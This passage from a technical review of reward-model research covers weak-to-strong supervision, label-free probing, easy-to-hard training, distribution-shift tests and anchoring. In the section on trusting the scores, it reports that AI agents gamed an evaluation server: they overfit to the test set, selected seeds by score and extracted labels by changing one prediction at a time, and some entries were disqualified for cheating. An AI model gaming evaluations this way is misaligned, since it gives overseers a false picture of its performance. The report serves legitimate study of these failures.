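| Base model well calibrated | 900 | 70% | 630 + 30 = 660 | 79% |
| Base model overconfident | 700 | 90% | 630 + 30 = 660 | 21% |

The program takes the prior as given, so it assumes the first situation. In the second, it would override the labels of a supervisor that was right nine times in ten. The real method uses more features than this simplified version, but its estimates still depend on the base model's probabilities. Retraining may not correct such a mistake, because the student learns from the faulty targets before the program uses its predictions.

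Using Bayes' rule here also assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently. If both tend to favor the longer response, the program will treat their agreement as evidence that the label is correct. Such shared errors are quite likely with preference data, because both models learned from similar text and bias toward length is common.

### Starting from a direction found without labels

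The method with a PGR of 0.93 relies on the weak labels even less. It starts with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way of looking for truth in a network's hidden states. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher writes each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the hidden state at the end of each version. Subtracting the average "yes" state from the first and the average "no" state from the second removes most of the effect of the added word. The researcher then fits a probe to find a direction in which the two versions have opposite scores, both far from zero. A true claim and its denial should fit this pattern, so the probe can be fitted without labeled answers.

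The agents' method applies the idea to preference pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. It runs as follows:

1. A probe searches each layer of the strong model, and the program keeps the layer where the search works best.
2. The search can't tell which end of the direction means "better", so the program chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. The program gives each pair a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is a small fraction of the lower one.
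4. The student trains for one pass on a sample that favors pairs with high weights.
5. The program makes small random changes to the student's added parameters and moves towards the changes that score better on a test without labels.
6. It repeats all this with 16 random seeds and averages the students' answers, leaving out the most extreme.

In the second step, the whole set of weak labels supplies a single bit of information. Given enough pairs, a supervisor that is right only slightly more than half the time would be enough to determine that bit. The labels have more influence in the fourth step, but mostly on pairs where the strong model's hidden states already support them.

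The test in the fifth step rewards a student for being certain and for giving the same verdict in either order. If $p$ is the student's probability that A is better when A comes first, and $p'$ is its probability that B is better when B comes first, the score for a pair is

$$\big(1-|p-(1-p')|\big)\times|2p-1|$$

The following cases use invented probabilities.

| Student's habit | $p$ | $p'$ | Score |
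|---|---|---|---|
| Has no preference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Picks whichever response comes first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Picks the longer response (here A) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Picks the correct response (here A) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The score reveals position bias but can't distinguish good judgment from a consistent preference for longer responses. A reward model that scores each response separately would gain less from this step because its scores don't depend on the order of the responses.

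As described earlier, CCS often picks up a prominent feature instead of the truth. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that also use weak labels, though they note that these methods rely on similar confidence losses. Weak labels should give some protection, because a direction unrelated to quality would match them only about half the time, so few pairs beyond those expected by chance would get high weights. The labels wouldn't protect the student from a feature that the supervisor also favors.

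### How far to trust the scores

Wen and colleagues' PGRs are probably too high. Agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so the test set became a validation set, as the researchers acknowledge. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also learned the correct labels for the five pairs they were least certain of by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that cheated on math and code, but repeated honest attempts against the same test set can also inflate the best score.

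Averaging 16 students usually improves accuracy, whatever labels they trained on. If the strong ceiling was a single model, part of the 0.93 comes from the averaging and would disappear if the ceiling were also an ensemble.

Wen and colleagues applied two of the ideas to math and code to check that they weren't specific to chat preferences. The researchers allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods.

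| Method | Chat preferences | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| A second leading method | Not identified | 0.75 | Worse than the weak supervisor |

The best method did well on all three tasks, and its score on code was about double the hand-tuned method's. The second method depended heavily on the strong model's zero-shot answers, which were much less accurate on code. The Bayesian example suggests how this dependence could do harm. If the base model gives the wrong solution an 80% chance and a 70%-reliable label favors the right one, the corrected target gives the wrong one a probability of 0.63, while plain fine-tuning would have favored the right one.

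The math result also calls for some caution, because agents that worked directly on that task had noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On code, they had grouped solutions by which model seemed to have written them. Methods that exploited such patterns scored well even on the harder problems intended to catch such methods.

Even if discounted, these results suggest that poor elicitation was a large part of why strong students recovered so little from weak preference labels in 2023. With the same two models, better methods raised the PGR from 0.23 to several times that. They couldn't have done this if the raters' taste had accounted for most of the gap. The evidence is imperfect, because a student can do well on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 without knowing what HelpSteer's raters like, and the server's feedback could have conveyed some of the raters' taste to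 the agents.

### The trial with Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tested one of the agents' methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of chat helpfulness preferences and its own training infrastructure. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as the EM approach, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method.

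The researchers attribute this to the first step of the method. When they asked the base model to choose between A and B, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the worked example, a prior of 0.8 raised the target for A from 0.30 to 0.63. With a prior of 0.52, the target would be 0.32, so the student would train on almost the original label.

They suspect that they asked the question badly, not that the base model lacked the judgment. They tested only single-token answers, without letting the model reason first or comparing the probabilities of longer continuations. The label-free experiments described earlier partly support this explanation, because direct questions understated base models' judgment there too, and repeated training produced usable preference labels from pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. Taking the prior from such labels would test the method more fairly than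 Anthropic's experiment did.

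## Judgments on cases unlike the labelled ones

A deployed reward model scores many responses that look little like the pairs it was trained on. Researchers call a test in-distribution if its cases come from the same source as the training labels, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The difference matters because several ranking rules can fit the same labels and still disagree about a new case. For example, reward models pretrained with different random seeds were about equally accurate on held-out pairs but often picked different summaries as the best.

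### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

The most important unfamiliar cases are questions that people can't answer reliably. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that even people with a PhD, or studying for one, get up to 40% of some specialized physics questions wrong. Labels for such questions would contain many errors, so the paper tests whether a model trained only on easy questions can answer hard ones.

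They took four public sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics, and split each into easy and hard by measures such as grade level or the number of reasoning steps. On grade-school word problems, for instance, easy meant two or three steps and hard meant six to eleven. They gave Llama 2 70B easy examples in one run and hard examples in another, and compared both with the same model given no examples. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

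$$\text{SGR}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard}-\text{unsupervised}}$$

If a model scored 50% on hard questions with no examples, 64% with easy examples and 66% with hard ones, the SGR would be 14/16, or 88%. Measured SGRs were usually between 70% and 100%, and changed little between models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Easy examples gave better results than hard ones when the hard ones had more labelling errors or cost so much more that a fixed budget bought fewer of them.

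These were question-answering tests, but one of the methods, a linear probe, works much like a reward model. It scores each possible answer and picks the highest. The easy examples can't have taught the model college-level physics, so its knowledge of the hard answers must have come from pretraining. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data elicits this knowledge however hard the question is. A high SGR doesn't show how much knowledge there was to elicit, though, because it could also arise if the model needed little more from the examples than the format of the task, as in the earlier experiment where one randomly labelled example was nearly enough.

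Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on reward models in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They started from Llemma, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics, and used MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. They trained reward models on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, then used them to judge solutions at levels 4 and 5. The labels recorded whether steps or whole solutions were correct, not which ones raters preferred.

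One use of such a reward model is weighted voting. The solver writes many solutions to a problem, the reward model scores each one, and the answer with the highest total score is chosen. One problem in the paper is to find the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. The right answer is 864, and a solver that doesn't convert the units gets 6. Suppose three solutions give 6, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two give 864, with scores of 0.5 and 0.7. A majority vote picks 6, but the weighted vote picks 864 by 1.2 to 0.6.

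Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on the hard problems, though the reward models were trained without labelled solutions at that level. The best 34-billion-parameter solver reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test when a reward model ranked 1,024 solutions to each problem. Majority votes over 256 solutions from solvers of the same size had reached 43% to 46%. In a similar experiment on programming, a reward model trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 programs per problem, and the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 6.0% to 10.7%. A perfect selector choosing from the same programs would have reached about 18%.

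The results are weaker where the reward model was used to train the solver. The table shows the share of hard problems that a 7-billion-parameter solver got right, for two training datasets.

| Training | Step labels from people | Step labels generated automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Example solutions to easy problems | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding correct final answers | 14.1% | 15.3% |
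| Reinforcement learning on all problems instead, adding the reward model's scores | 14.9% | 16.0% |

The test has about 260 hard problems, so the change from the second row to the third amounts to about two problems in each column. With another training method, adding hard problems scored by the reward model lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. Perhaps the solver learned to write solutions that the reward model scored too highly, which is a risk when nobody can check the answers to the hard problems.

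Both studies used Llama 2-generation models, which are far weaker than current ones, and problems whose solutions people had already written down. Newer models know more, so training on easy examples has more knowledge to bring out. But Hase and colleagues also found signs that the benefit shrinks when the gap between training and test questions is wide enough, and developers would now want models to generalize across a wider gap.

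### Reward models that favor what is common in text

In easy-to-hard tests, correctness separates good responses from bad ones in both training and testing. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a training set with a test set, and designed some of them so that this would not hold. They trained reward models mostly from LLaMA 30B, a base model. Some shifts are simply large. For example, a reward model trained to judge Python programs was right on 84% of pairs about US history, which looks like strong evidence of a general ability to recognize good answers.

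Other shifts test for a particular mistake. In one, the reward model trains on ordinary instructions and exam questions, then judges responses to prompts in which the responder is offered a reward for disobeying. In a simplified example, the responder must name an animal that barks without using capital letters, but would receive $100 for using them. The reward model should prefer the lowercase answer, which follows the instruction. Clymer and colleagues report that reward models often preferred the disobedient response, which a person who wanted the $100 might write.

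Some of the reward models that did well on the large shifts failed these tests. The percentages below are pairwise accuracies. The zero-shot column gives the accuracy of a rule that uses no training and picks the response with the higher probability under the base model. For the last column, the researchers trained the same network on a few hundred examples of the same kind as those in the test.

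| Training set | Test | Reward model | Zero-shot | Trained on the test's kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Obeying despite a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| Programming | Preferring a wrong answer when the user asks for one | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Programming | Avoiding common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| Pattern puzzles | Avoiding a typical human slip in reasoning | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
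| Pattern puzzles | Not mimicking the user's mistake | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

The last column suggests that the network could already make these distinctions, though training on a few hundred examples may have taught it some of this ability. The result in the first row is closer to chance than to what a preference for disobedience would produce. The puzzle-trained model, by contrast, was wrong on 87% of the reasoning pairs but almost always right about the user's mistake, so the failures depend heavily on the pairing of training data and test.

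Clymer and colleagues think that reward models learn to favor personas that resemble internet text rather than to judge whether a response follows instructions. Across the distribution shifts, reward model accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with zero-shot accuracy. The reward models chose correctly on 66% of test pairs and agreed with the zero-shot choice on 70%. The agreement is surprising because a new reward head has no built-in tendency to score probable text higher.

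The overlap in mistakes barely depended on how useful probability had been as a cue in the training sets (a correlation of 0.2), which counts against the explanation that the reward models learned to rely on it there. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, are more prominent in the network, so training picks them up first. They describe their evidence for this as weak. The labels still matter on this account, since the correlation disappeared when the researchers switched to training sets whose labels mostly contradicted the zero-shot choice.

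As reward models grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters, their accuracy rose on the large shifts but, on average, not on the shifts that test for particular mistakes. The larger models also shared more of their mistakes with the zero-shot rule. This range of sizes is narrow, and the researchers ran early models at reduced numerical precision.

### Reading the hidden states instead

Clymer and colleagues then tried methods that take a verdict from the network's internal activations without retraining the network. The best was mass mean shift:

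1. Record the network's activations as it reads the good and bad responses in the training set.
2. Average the activations for the good responses, average those for the bad ones, and subtract. The result is a direction from bad to good.
3. For a new pair, subtract one response's activations from the other's and check whether the difference points along that direction.

Each method's score was its gain in accuracy over the zero-shot rule, divided by the network's accuracy when trained on the same kind of example as the test. On the 15 hardest shifts, mass mean shift, which reads the network's activations, averaged 12%, about a quarter of the 48% that would have matched training on the test's kind of example. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 4%. Even mass mean shift was close to chance or below it on six of the 15 shifts.

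The order was reversed in-distribution, where fine-tuning was right 94% of the time and mass mean shift 86%. Fine-tuning can fit the training labels more closely, including any accidental patterns in them.

In a second shift with such a pattern, the better response is always the shorter one in the training pairs and always the longer one in the test pairs. A model that learned to follow instructions and a model that learned to like short answers would score the same in training. Fine-tuning scored 0.00 on this shift, which means the fine-tuned model was wrong on nearly every test pair, while a random direction scored 0.52. Mass mean shift scored highest, at 0.63. Most of its improvement over fine-tuning came from no longer following the length rule, and only the 0.11 above the random direction came from telling good responses from bad ones.

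A few labels on cases like those in the test can make a large difference. For most of the shifts that Clymer and colleagues examined, replacing six of the 650 training examples completely changed the result, including one shift where the model had mimicked the user's mistakes. The rule of preferring shorter responses was harder to remove, and it persisted even when 10% of the training pairs favored the longer response. Clymer and colleagues suspect that the network memorized the exceptions instead of unlearning the rule.

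### From one preference dataset to another

Real preference datasets also differ from one another. In their weak-to-strong experiments, Le and colleagues tested each model on its own dataset and on datasets it hadn't trained on. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. It also includes two other versions of the large model, which are described below the table.

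| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Strong student on the supervisor's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Strong model on HelpSteer3's original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Strong model on the test dataset's own labels | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |
| Anchored student | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

The student beat its supervisor on HelpSteer3 and came within four points of the ceiling, but it did barely better than chance on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. A developer who tested it only on HelpSteer3 would have missed this failure. The model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also did poorly on Anthropic's comparisons, so weak supervision was only part of the problem.

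Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data, and GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings. Some of these differences could reflect different standards of helpfulness, in which case a judge that applied one dataset's standard perfectly would score worse on another.

Le and colleagues emphasize how fragile the students are, but the plain student beat its supervisor in 22 of the 24 tests on an unfamiliar dataset, across both model families and all six datasets. Its average gain over the supervisor was 2.4 points on unfamiliar datasets and 1.2 points on the dataset it had trained on. The student's own starting model may have helped most where the supervisor's training was least relevant.

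### Anchoring the student to its starting model

If fine-tuning on one dataset damages general features, a penalty for changing them should help. Le and colleagues' method, which they call ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the strong model from before fine-tuning and compares the two networks' hidden states as they read the same response:

$$D(x,y)=\frac{1}{n\,d}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big\lVert h_t-h_t^{\text{ref}}\big\rVert^2$$

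$n$ is the number of tokens in response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $d$ is the length of a hidden state. $h_t$ is the student's final-layer hidden state at token $t$, and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's. $D$ is therefore the average squared change in each number. The loss for a pair of responses $y_a$ and $y_b$ is

$$L = L_{\text{weak}}+\lambda\,\big[D(x,y_a)+D(x,y_b)\big]$$

$L_{\text{weak}}$ is the usual loss on the supervisor's labels, and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. If every number in the hidden states moved by 10, the penalty would be 0.02, which is small next to the loss of 0.69 for an undecided model. If every number moved by 50, it would be 0.5. The student can therefore adjust its hidden states freely at first, and the penalty matters only once they have moved a long way.

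Anchored students did better than plain students on both the dataset they had trained on and unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar datasets, anchoring cut the average shortfall from about 6.4 points to 5.45. On the training dataset, anchored students beat their ceilings by 0.11 points. To test whether the hidden states had kept more useful information, Le and colleagues froze several students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted new linear heads with correct labels. The head on the anchored student was 4.9 points more accurate on Anthropic's comparisons than the head on the plain student.

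The gain outside the training dataset is still less than a point on average, because most of the shortfall there comes from the change of dataset rather than the weak labels.

Anchoring also fails in some cases. When the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was tested on Anthropic's comparisons, anchoring lowered its accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%, below its supervisor's. Training on HelpSteer3's original labels gave 58.4%. SEAM, the method in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model picks the label, reached 67.6% on this test, although its accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself was only 64.2%. Perhaps the strong model's reasons reflected a general idea of helpfulness that suited Anthropic's raters better than HelpSteer3's labels did. But SEAM isn't a general remedy, because its students were worse than plain ones on average across all the unfamiliar datasets.

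The best penalty strength is also unsettled. Of the three values tested, the smallest gave the best or equal best result in all nine comparisons, and an even smaller one might do better, though at zero the method is plain fine-tuning. Stronger pulls towards the starting model can reduce accuracy. When the researchers moved the Llama student's parameters halfway back, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell from 75.7% to 56.8%. The starting model's features are useful, but the student still needs the labels to turn them into a score.

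Le and colleagues describe the frozen reference as a pretrained model, but it is instruction-tuned, so anchoring the Llama student to it also preserves what the student learned from Meta's preference training. Anchoring a base model to a frozen copy of itself would show how much pretraining alone contributes.

### A recovered gap of 1,537.5%

The tiny gap between the Qwen supervisor and its ceiling on PKU-SafeRLHF, noted earlier, produces an even more extreme performance gap recovered (PGR) for a student trained with the confidence loss. The supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and this student 89.20%. The PGR is

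$$\frac{89.20-87.97}{88.05-87.97}=\frac{1.23}{0.08}=15.375$$

or 1,537.5%. The student's gain is modest, about 15 of the 1,222 test pairs, but the ceiling got only about one more pair right than the supervisor. If the ceiling had got one fewer right than the supervisor, the same student would have a PGR of about −1,500%. The supervisor's and the ceiling's accuracies each varied between training runs by several times the size of this gap (their standard deviations were 0.48 and 0.42 points).

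Le and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also report gains in points, which remain easy to interpret when the gap is small. The SGR has the same weakness, since its denominator can also approach zero when hard examples barely help.

### When labels carry over

Whether a set of labels covers a new case is partly a mathematical question. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, answer it with a quantity they call connectivity:

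$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,\,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\text{Var}_{\text{test}}[f-g]}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring functions the reward model could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the gap between $f$'s scores for the two responses in a training pair. The numerator measures how much the two functions differ on the training pairs, and the denominator measures how much they differ on test responses to the same prompt. The infimum is the smallest value this ratio can approach across all choices of $f$ and $g$. If it is close to zero, two reward models could have nearly the same score gaps on the training pairs and still rank the test responses differently.

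In a simplified version of the length example, each response has one number for correctness and one for brevity, and its score is a weighted sum of the two. The two responses in each training pair differ by one unit on both numbers. In a share $s$ of the pairs, the more correct response is longer, and in the rest it is shorter. If the two numbers vary independently among the test responses and each has a variance of one, connectivity is $2s$ for $s$ up to one half.

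| Training pairs in which correctness and brevity conflict | Connectivity | Upper limit on the error, relative to the last row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No limit |
| 1% | 0.02 | 50× |
| 10% | 0.2 | 5× |
| 50% | 1 | 1× |

The last column follows from a theorem in the paper, which bounds the squared error in the learned score gaps by a quantity proportional to $1/\lambda_{\text{conn}}$. The actual error may be much smaller. With no conflicting pairs, no number of labels can show whether a response won because it was correct or because it was short. If 10% of pairs conflicted, a model this simple could separate the two, but LLaMA 30B kept its length rule at that share. A large network can also memorize individual pairs, so it can represent many more functions, and its connectivity would be lower than the table suggests.

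The other condition is a large enough margin, the true difference in score between two responses. If the error in a learned score gap is smaller than the true gap, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly. Labels therefore carry over best when the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test and the true score gaps are large.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on real preference data. They kept Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fixed and trained a separate linear reward head on its hidden states for each of four datasets, using 10,000 pairs per dataset. They then tested every head on UltraFeedback responses.

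| Training dataset | Average margin | Connectivity to the test (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Reddit votes had the smallest margins but generalized better than the two datasets with safety comparisons, probably because they cover a wider range of requests. Connectivity doesn't perfectly predict accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of Anthropic's data but about the same accuracy. In the paper's synthetic experiments, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

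Even the head trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety comparisons was right on about three quarters of general requests. Like the votes from the mathematics board, these labels seem to have selected a general sense of quality that the network already had. Some of that sense may come from Llama's instruction tuning. The test labels came from a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the two networks may share preferences that human raters wouldn't.

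Connectivity can be calculated from the responses in the training comparisons and the test responses, without knowing which response won each comparison. A developer could therefore check whether existing labels cover a set of hard questions before anyone knows the right answers. But the measure can't detect raters who are consistently wrong.

### Correctness and its rivals

One explanation for both the favorable and unfavorable results would be that a reward model judges new cases by the feature that is prominent in its starting model and consistent with its labels. In Sun and colleagues' mathematics data, solutions can go wrong in many ways, and no single stylistic feature separates the wrong ones from the right ones, so few features other than correctness would have fitted the labels as well. Correctness was also likely to be prominent in Llemma's hidden states, because Llemma was trained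 on a great deal of mathematics.

In the length shift, brevity fitted the training labels perfectly and was probably easier for the network to detect than quality. The $100 shift is different because its training pairs contained no offers of money, so they couldn't distinguish obeying an instruction from writing what people usually write. The choice between those rules depended on which was more prominent in the network after pretraining. The political statements described earlier are similar, since labels that followed the speaker's leaning were as coherent as labels that followed the facts.

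This account also predicts that easy-to-hard training will sometimes fail, and GENIES reports an example. After training on easy programming problems, LLaMA 30B was slightly worse at judging hard ones than the zero-shot rule was. The labels may have favored some feature of easy programs that doesn't matter in hard ones, but the paper doesn't identify the cause.

The account suggests a way to collect labels for problems like the average-speed question, where most raters prefer a friendly wrong answer to a curt right one. Raters could instead compare answers to arithmetic problems so easy that they notice every mistake. Some pairs would have to set a curt correct answer against a friendly wrong one, because if the friendlier answer were always correct, the labels would fit a preference for friendliness just as well as a preference for correctness.

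A reward model trained this way could then score "40 km/h" higher, even though most raters would choose the other answer, if it had learned in pretraining how to average speeds over equal distances. If it had instead learned the common method of adding the two speeds and halving the result, the easy labels would not correct that mistake. The reward model would then score the wrong answer higher, because it had learned to favor correct answers and this method produces the wrong one.
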